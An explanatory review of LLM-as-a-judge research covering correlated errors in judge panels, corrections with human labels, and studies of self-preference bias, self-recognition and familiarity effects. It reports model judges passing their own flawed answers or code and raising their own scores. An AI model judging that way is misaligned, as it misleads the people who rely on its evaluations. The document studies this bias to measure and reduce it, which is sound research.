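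The count rises when the measure keeps human disagreement instead of reducing it to a single correct label. If 60 of 100 people chose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, a judge that picks the second label is closer to human opinion than one that picks the third, but Kohli's measure counts both as equally wrong. Li and colleagues therefore calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would reproduce the full human split as accurately as the panel's votes do. They found 2.3 on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from the human split are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A panel can do well on the second measure and badly on the first, because varied errors still make its votes less accurate.

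Another panel, of ten judges, was somewhat more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among them, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

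### Why an earlier study favoured panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reported that a panel of three small models judged better than one large model, GPT-4, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost. The panel consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Command R from Cohere, where Verga and colleagues worked. On three sets of questions with reference answers, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. On the first set, agreement was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

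This doesn't contradict Kohli, because the comparison is different. The same panel has hardly any advantage over its own best member. On that first set, Haiku alone scored 0.749. On the second, the panel beat Command R by 0.906 to 0.902, and on the third it lost to Haiku by 0.867 to 0.873. The panel had a clearer lead in reproducing a public ranking of chatbots, with a correlation of 0.917 compared with 0.883 for its best members.

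GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on the question sets. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge instead of comparing each answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

A panel is still a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor judge when there is no labelled data to show which judge is best. The best judge also changes with the task. In Kohli's study it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. However, a panel gives little protection against errors that most judges share.

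### Better ways to combine the votes

Kohli tested whether a better way of combining votes could recover the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Giving more accurate judges more weight, which requires an answer key, raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. It did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. Across the four tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

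Choosing different members may help more than reweighting the same ones. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In every case they found a panel that was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and more varied in its errors. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Weaker judges that made different errors thus helped these panels more than strong judges that repeated the other members' errors. The researchers selected and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

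#### Letting a minority reject

A majority vote makes little sense if most judges approve nearly everything, as they did in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. Human labels already existed for one model's feedback, and experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five more. The judges typically approved over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a judge could miss most of them and still look accurate.

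One study used a panel of 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model, and a majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points. Much of the majority vote's error came from missing or malformed verdicts, and repairing them reduced its largest error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

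However, a panel can estimate the overall share of valid comments accurately and still review individual comments poorly. The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority. Among 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 valid comments and pass about 52 of the 75 invalid ones at the reported rates. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimate of 93.5% is close to the true 92.5%.

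A lower threshold would not solve the problem. About 26% of the invalid comments passed all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. Only about 58% of the valid comments passed all 14, so letting any single judge veto a comment would have rejected about 42% of the valid ones. The threshold of four also came from the human labels, and a different task might need a different one.

#### Pulling judges towards a consensus

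*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct judges without human labels. Each of ten models judged pairs of answers, and the results fed into Elo ratings, which chess uses to score players from their wins and losses. A small neural network adjusted how much each comparison counted, partly according to how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own. The network learned to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

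The spread between judges fell by up to 63.4%. The judges also moved closer to the human ranking: on 100 new prompts with human preferences, their average correlation with it rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method removes biases peculiar to one judge, such as an unusually strong preference for its own answers, but not biases that most judges share, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge it may reinforce. The correlated errors in the other studies are of this shared kind, so consensus is a doubtful substitute for ground truth.

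#### Correcting the score with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct a judge's score directly. Suppose a judge approves a share t of valid items and rejects a share s of invalid ones. If g is the true share of valid items, the judge will approve

a = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − s)

and solving for g gives

g = (a − (1 − s)) / (t + s − 1)

If a judge with t = 0.96 and s = 0.25 approves 94.4% of a model's comments, the implied true share is 92.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted such equations jointly for all 14 judges and 14 generators. With labels for five generators, the largest error on a sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without labels, it was 15.8 points, worse than the repaired majority vote.

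The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. In the example, the divisor is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of almost five points in the result. For a judge that does no better than chance, t + s equals 1, so the divisor is zero and the formula can't be used. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the number of labels needed rises steeply as a judge approaches chance.

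The correction also assumes that t and s are the same for every generator. This may not hold, because Kuai and colleagues found that a judge's approvals were less reliable for generators whose errors resembled its own. The correction also adjusts only the overall score, so it doesn't identify which approved comments are wrong.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Experts can avoid the assumption by labeling some of the new model's own answers. Suppose a judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random 200 of them and find that 85% are right, while the judge approves 91% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected score is 84%. This estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, but the 200 expert labels limit its precision.

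Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many expert labels a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each expert label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels.

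The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and a judge errs on 10. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 1,800 expert labels alone. A judge that approves everything also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts are useless. High agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge can save.

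In tests on multiple-choice questions and on Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench comparisons, the possible savings in labels were usually smaller than the theorem allows. The savings exceeded half of the labels only when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model or, by a small margin, when the judge could express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no.

The limit applies to any substitute for ground truth, including a panel's majority vote or poorly instructed human raters. It holds when experts label a random sample and judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where judging is much easier, a judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates, and the limit loosens in proportion. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

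## Self-preference: bias or correct judgement?

A judge that shares the generator's mistakes passes flawed work no matter who wrote it. Self-preference is a different charge: that a judge favours work because the work is its own. The argument for such a bias has three premises:

1. Judges choose their own outputs more often than other models' outputs.
2. The outputs they choose are no better than the ones they reject.
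3. They choose them because the outputs are their own.

A judge's preference for its own answers is weak evidence of bias on its own, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own. Even picking its own wrong answer over a right one does not establish favouritism, because the judge might have picked the same wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### How often judges choose their own answers

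Some models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, and some rate them lower. Zhang and colleagues had several models judge the same answers to prompts from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

Chen and colleagues had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. On 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B preferred its own answer in 1.7% of comparisons, the lowest share, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 55.2%, the highest. Many comparisons can end in ties, so a share below 50% does not mean that the judge preferred its opponents' answers.

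Judges that solved more problems also chose themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the study's three tasks. Unbiased judges would show the same pattern. The raw share can even make a judge appear to favour itself when it chooses itself too rarely. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. A panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen chose itself slightly too rarely. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that the raw gap in favour of a judge's own work disappeared after correcting for quality and removing two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

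### Whether the preference is deserved

Answer keys let us check the second premise directly. Chen and colleagues used the maths problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the short programming tasks in MBPP+. The judges saw the two answers without the models' names and replied with a single letter to indicate the better answer or a tie.

The study reports three measures, each averaged over the seven opponents:

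- Overall self-preference is the share of all comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer.
- Legitimate self-preference looks only at comparisons in which exactly one answer is right. Among those where the judge chose its own answer, it is the share in which that answer was the right one.
- Harmful self-preference looks only at comparisons in which the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. It is the share in which the judge still prefers its own.

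For Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

| Task | Overall | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Facts (MMLU) | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

At first sight the maths row looks contradictory. Where one answer was right and the other wrong, nearly all of the judge's choices of its own answer were correct, yet it also defended its own wrong answers most of the time. Both are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong on a problem that its opponent gets right. These invented numbers give roughly the same percentages:

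| Case | Comparisons | Own answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right, other wrong | 500 | 475 |
| Own answer wrong, other right | 20 | 17 |
| Both right or both wrong | 480 | 58 |

The judge chooses its own answer in 550 of 1,000 comparisons (55%). Where only one answer is right, it chooses its own 492 times, and 475 of those choices (97%) are correct. In the 20 comparisons where only the other answer is right, it chooses its own 17 times (85%).

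The high legitimate share is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. In this example, a judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would be correct in 500 of 520 cases, or 96%. The measure therefore mostly reflects how good the model is at maths. For a reviewer, the other 20 cases matter more, because those are the errors a review is supposed to catch.

The 86.2% also needs care because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The judge scored 100% against five of them, all much weaker at maths. Such opponents are rarely right where Qwen2.5-72B is wrong, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of problems. The judge scored 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small, the other two opponents.

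The opponent mattered even more on the questions of fact. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against the tiny Llama-3.2-1B but only 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o. A model as small as Llama-3.2-1B may reach the right option by luck and explain it badly. A judge that rejects such an answer is mistaken, but the cause could be the poor explanation rather than self-preference.

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher harmful self-preference, most clearly on maths and facts. Exceptions included Llama-3.3-70B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-72B but preferred its own wrong maths answers only 34.3% of the time. One reason may be that the few problems a strong model fails are very hard, so it is likely to judge other answers to them badly too.

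### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

The third premise needs a comparison in which the judge faces the same hard question but has no answer of its own to favour. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built this control and applied it to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including both of those by teams led by a Chen. It works as follows:

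1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than that opponent's.
3. Put this substitute in place of the judge's answer, leave the opponent's answer as it was, and record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute. If several substitutes are available, take the average.
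4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Averaged over all such questions, the difference is the judge's excess preference for its own work.

Suppose a judge answers 12 to a maths problem and its opponent correctly answers 15. When the judge compares the two, it gives its own answer a 60% chance of being better. When it compares 15 with another model's wrong answer, 18, it gives 18 a 55% chance. Earlier methods would have counted the whole 60% as harmful self-preference, but the control subtracts the 55% and counts only the remaining 5 points.

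Some of the real results look like this, with the substitute's figure calculated from the other two:

| Judge and test | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
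| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday chatbot requests, Qwen2.5-7B judged 2,261 comparisons in which its own answer was worse. On average, it gave that answer a 37.6% probability of being better. It gave other models' worse answers almost as high a probability, so authorship can explain only the remaining 4.9 percentage points. That difference is small but far too consistent to be due to chance.

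On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of understanding long texts, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers a third of the time, but it was more likely to vote for a wrong answer when another model had written it. Earlier methods would have reported the votes for its own wrong answers as a bias.

Across the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on questions they cannot answer. The excess remained statistically significant in 51% of the tests and was zero or negative in 44%. The judges were also about as undecided when the substitute answer replaced their own, which fits this explanation.

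The 89.6% matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in all tests except the four on news summaries. In this average, a judge that favours the substitutes over itself counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets a judge with a real excess. Capping those cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The main finding still holds, but the average hides large differences between judges. Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant excess on all three tests with answer keys: 20.0 points in maths, 19.3 on facts and 10.3 in code. It also had the highest harmful self-preference in maths in the original study, and roughly a third of that effect remained after the control.

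#### What the control can remove or leave behind

The substitute may contain the same mistake as the judge's own answer. If both models misread the maths problem and answered 12, the judge will find both answers equally convincing, and the excess will be zero. That is the right result for testing whether authorship matters, but it would mislead someone choosing a reviewer. The judge accepts the wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, and a judge from another family might have rejected it. The problem must be common on multiple-choice tests, since Kim and colleagues found that when two models both fail a question, they give the same wrong answer about half the time.

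Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests with answer keys, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. For most of the other judges, it stayed near or below zero. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of substitute matters little. A more informative check would use only substitutes that gave a different wrong answer. The gap between the two versions would measure how much of a judge's leniency comes from seeing an answer that matches its own.

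The excess that remains after the control can also include something other than self-preference. A strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing than a weak model's, and a strong judge's substitutes often come from weaker models. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the excess of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 11.6 to 3.9 points and that of Qwen2.5-72B again fell to 7.9. The standard errors are large, at about 4 points, but the drop suggests that part of the remaining excess reflects how convincing the wrong answers are.

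On the news summaries, the mismatch is probably in the opposite direction, with the substitutes better than GPT-4's own summaries. The substitutes came from later models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. A summary can lose to the same opponent that beat GPT-4's and still be better than GPT-4's, so the excess of −22.8 points is poor evidence that GPT-4 disfavours its own writing.

### Newer judges and criteria a program can check

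Most of the judges in these two studies date from 2024. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found more bias than the substitute-answer control would suggest. Its judges read one output and decided whether it met a single criterion, such as "no commas" or whether a program passed a particular test, rather than comparing answers. A computer could check each criterion exactly.

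The study looks at criteria that an output fails and measures how often a judge wrongly marks them as met. It divides the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple writing instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

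GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, so the ratio of 20 compares two rates that are probably low. Its few failed programs may also contain subtler bugs than weaker models' failed programs do. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and compared only programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was 1.1 among the hardest programs and at least 4.0 among the easier ones.

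Difficulty therefore does not fully explain these results, but they do not isolate the effect of authorship either. GPT-5 may approve its own bugs because it makes the same mistake when reviewing the code as when writing it, as with the leap-year function in the opening section. Another model's bug will usually come from a different mistake, which GPT-5 can detect. The ratio would then be high even if authorship had no effect on GPT-5's judgement. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need another model's program with the same bug.

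Pombal and colleagues came closer to such a control with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. They compared GPT-5's verdicts on its own replies and on Claude Sonnet 4.5's, using only criteria that both replies had failed. A majority vote of five models decided which criteria a reply had failed, since no program can check whether a reply has a suitable tone. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own replies 1.46 times as often as Claude's, close to the 1.52 times found without this restriction. GPT-5's leniency raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored others, enough to change the order of closely matched models. The two Llama models in the study were stricter with their own replies.

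### Answers of equal quality

Where no answer key exists, an experimenter can try to satisfy the second premise by comparing only answers that are equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

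Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. As a baseline, the model also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers had picked one answer in each of these pairs beforehand as the target. The bias score is the rate at which the model chose its own answers minus the rate at which it chose the targets.

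LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral.

Seven of the 20 models were poor judges in general, picking the better answer in fewer than 80% of easy cases, where the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three were within 8 points either way. A model's bias had no clear relation to the average quality of its answers.

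This design avoids the problem of hard questions but has its own weaknesses. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it corrects for position bias instead. The baseline's definition lets either answer in a pair of other models' answers serve as the target, so a judge that always gives the same verdict in both orders will choose the target half the time on average, whatever its tastes. A liking for long answers can therefore still look like self-preference.

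"Equal quality" also means that two particular models, GPT-5 and Gemini, rated the answers as equal. Their scores agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the scores on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative self-preference score may therefore mean that it rates its own answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini do, perhaps correctly.

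The same model can also lean in opposite directions on different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself on everyday requests, was close to neutral on the medical conversations of Pombal and colleagues, and was more lenient with its own code. This pattern fits a mixture of tastes and shared mistakes better than a general preference for its own work, which should appear on all three tasks. But three tests with three different measures can't settle the question.

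### Does longer reasoning help?

A judge can reply with a verdict at once or first write out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning sharply reduces harmful self-preference. They tested each judge without reasoning, with a short step-by-step explanation, and in a version trained to reason at length. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share of cases in which the judge defended its own wrong answer against a right one was:

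| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Facts | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a similar result for other biases, though it did not test self-preference. Judges that reasoned first were less influenced by the length and order of answers and by what a majority supposedly thought.

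The last column does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the long reasoner was a different model, which DeepSeek had trained further from the same base. It wrote its own answers and failed on different problems, so it judged a different set of mistakes. Comparing no reasoning with short reasoning isolates that effect better, because the model and its answers stay the same.

A judge that works through a maths problem before voting may find the right answer and then reject wrong answers from every source, including itself. The reduction could therefore reflect better judgement without greater impartiality. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues repeated their substitution test with short reasoning, and they describe the results as inconsistent. In maths, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.4 to 18.9.

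Their tables show somewhat more benefit from reasoning than this description suggests. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five judges on the factual questions. Most of the exceptions were in maths, where the original study had found large improvements. The two versions of the test used different numbers of examples, so the comparison is rough.

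Pombal and colleagues found no benefit for newer models. GPT-5's ratio on the writing instructions was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, but the margins of error are too wide to distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

These findings can both be true, because a ratio can rise while both rates fall. Suppose a judge without reasoning wrongly passes 10% of failed criteria in both its own work and others'. With reasoning, it wrongly passes 4.8% in its own work and 3% in others'. A plain rate of the kind Chen and colleagues report would fall by more than half, while the ratio Pombal and colleagues use would rise from 1 to 1.6. A developer who wants fewer bugs to get through should use the reasoning judge. Someone ranking models against each other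 has more reason to worry, since the judge's remaining errors now favour its own work.

Comparisons between related models don't show a clear advantage for reasoning either. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three models built on Qwen2.5-32B against the verdicts of their outside panel. The ordinary version overrated itself by 2.6 points, one reasoning version by 4.8 and another by 0.6. In Yang and colleagues' study, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a bias of 12.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary version.

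Yang and colleagues also asked four of the models that favoured themselves to explain their reasoning before choosing, which sometimes increased the bias slightly. When they instead had the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of these five choices as the verdict, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, although more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat alone.

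Reading reasoning can affect a judge in the opposite way from writing it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing the generator's reasoning along with the answer can mislead a judge. The pattern was similar whether the model was judging an answer it had just written or acting as an outside judge, so knowing that the work was its own did not seem to mislead it.

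## Familiar text, style and self-recognition

In most experiments on self-preference, nobody tells the judge which answer is its own. If it still favours its own answer, the cause must lie in the text. One explanation is self-recognition, in which the judge distinguishes its own text from text by others and favours it for that reason. The other is familiarity, in which the judge overrates any text that is predictable to it. Its own text is usually more predictable to it than other models' text.

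A judge that favours only text it recognises as its own should be fair when it compares two other models, but one that favours familiar text will also be unfair to a model that writes unusually, even when none of the answers is its own.

### Can a judge recognise its own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made self-recognition the best-known explanation for self-preference. The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections with human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise the same articles. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which of the two it had written and which was better. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities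 over the two. In another test, they showed the model a single summary, asked it to answer yes or no to whether it had written it, and had it rate the summary from 1 to 5.

In the paired test, GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from those by people but not from those by the other two models. When shown a single summary, only GPT-4 had any real ability to tell authors apart, and even GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written the summary, including when it had. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative came from a person.

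The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs of summaries of 500 articles. On the other 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time. They also preferred their own summaries more strongly than before. Across the different versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly in a straight line with recognition accuracy, even when a model was trained on one collection of articles and tested on the other.

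### What the correlation leaves open

This is better evidence than a correlation among models without this training, because the experimenters increased recognition and preference rose too. But the training may have changed more than recognition. The recognition and preference questions both present two summaries and ask the model to choose one, so a model that has learned from hundreds of examples to choose its own summary may keep doing so when asked which is better.

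To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. This confirms that the two scores are correlated but makes it less clear that recognition causes the preference. Suppose training has taught a model to pick the longer summary whatever the question, and its own summary is longer in 80% of pairs. It will then both "recognise" and "prefer" its own summary 80% of the time, and length alone explains both results. The researchers reply that if a model recognises itself by length, then length is part of recognition, not a competing explanation. They call their results initial evidence for a causal link.

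Causation could also run the other way, with the model claiming whichever text it thinks is better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Davidson and others that found no consistent self-recognition. When asked to find their own answer, the models in that study picked the one they considered best. Panickssery and colleagues tested one form of reverse causation, that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning to those from after. But this doesn't rule out that a model guesses authorship from quality.

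Many later models also do badly when asked directly whether they wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models this way, and most scored below 90%. If each model wrote a tenth of the texts, a model that always answered no would score 90%. The models did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written a text.

### Predictable text

Familiarity requires no knowledge of who wrote what. The usual measure is perplexity, which combines the probabilities that the model gives to successive words:

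perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. (Real models work with pieces of words.) Take two sentences with the same meaning, and made-up probabilities for one judge:

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily | 1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |
| Swallow one pill daily | 1/64, 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 | 8 |

A judge that rates text by its predictability rather than its quality will score the first sentence higher, even if a nurse wrote it and the judge wrote the second.

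Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea on Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted for one of two models' answers or declared a tie. They first measured how much eight judges favoured their own answers. They defined this bias as the judge's rate of agreement with people when people preferred its answer, minus its rate of agreement when people preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs that its own answer had won (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 that it had lost (42.5%). This gave it a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight. Two other judges had a clear bias, and three had slightly negative values.

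The measure assumes that the human votes are right. If GPT-4's answer had been better every time, and the 278 votes against it were careless mistakes, a perfect judge would have agreed with all of the 1,960 votes and none of the 278, giving it a bias of 1, the maximum. A high value shows that the judge disagrees with human votes mostly in its own favour, but not that the judge is wrong.

For their main test, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much more predictable one answer in each pair was to the judge than the other. They then compared how strongly the judge's choices and people's votes followed that difference. Four of the six judges favoured predictable answers more than people did, and they did so about as strongly whether or not the pair included their own answer. The researchers concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text. The choices of models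 from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations also followed predictability more closely than people's votes did, but the data contained no human votes on those models' own answers.

The argument has two gaps. The test left out GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexity values were not available. Also, one of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, should have favoured itself, because it overrated predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text, but its bias was slightly negative. Overrating predictable text was common among these early judges, but it did not produce self-preference in all of them.

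#### What familiarity predicts for other models' text

If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also overrate other models that write similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in which no judge saw its own output. It used two sizes of model from each of four open families, all released in 2024. For a typical judge, answers from its own family had a perplexity of about 2, and answers from other families had a perplexity of about 4.

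Judges gave extra support to answers from their own family, but this effect shrank by 61% when the analysis accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability caused the extra support. Related models often give the same answer in similar words, so a judge may support a relative's answer because the judge agrees with it, and that agreement would also make the answer predictable.

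### A case that separates the explanations

In a hypothetical comparison, a judge sees two explanations of why the sky is blue that experts consider equally good. A person wrote the first in plain textbook prose, and its perplexity for the judge is 3. The judge wrote the second, but another model then paraphrased it into a chatty style, which raised its perplexity to 12.

| Cause of the bias | Human text, perplexity 3 | Judge's own text, perplexity 12 |
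|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Overrated | Not overrated |
| Recognition by content | Not overrated | Overrated |
| Recognition by wording | Overrated if the judge takes it for its own | Not overrated |

If the judge prefers the human text, its preference can't come from recognising its own content. But it may have mistaken the person's prose for its own because of the wording. To test this, the experimenter has to ask the judge, in a separate session, which of the two texts it wrote. With many such texts, the experimenter can compare those that are equally predictable to the judge and check whether it gives higher ratings to the ones it claims to have written. However, a judge that claims to have written whatever it thinks is good would produce the same pattern.

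A judge may also prefer an answer because it is the one the judge would have given, as with correlated errors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* raised this possibility. The judge would not need to recognize its own writing or find the wording familiar.

### Rewriting the answers

The closest real tests change the wording of answers and see whether the verdicts change. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this using their DBG score, which compares a judge with a panel of three outside models treated as the gold standard. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that answer. Qwen2.5-72B scored −2.2 points against Llama-3.1-70B, meaning it chose its own answers slightly less often than the panel did. The panel agreed with human annotators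 on 74 of the 100 pairs checked.

A high DBG score can also come from poor judgement. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. If the panel preferred the smallest model's answers only 8% of the time, a judge that chose at random would score 42.

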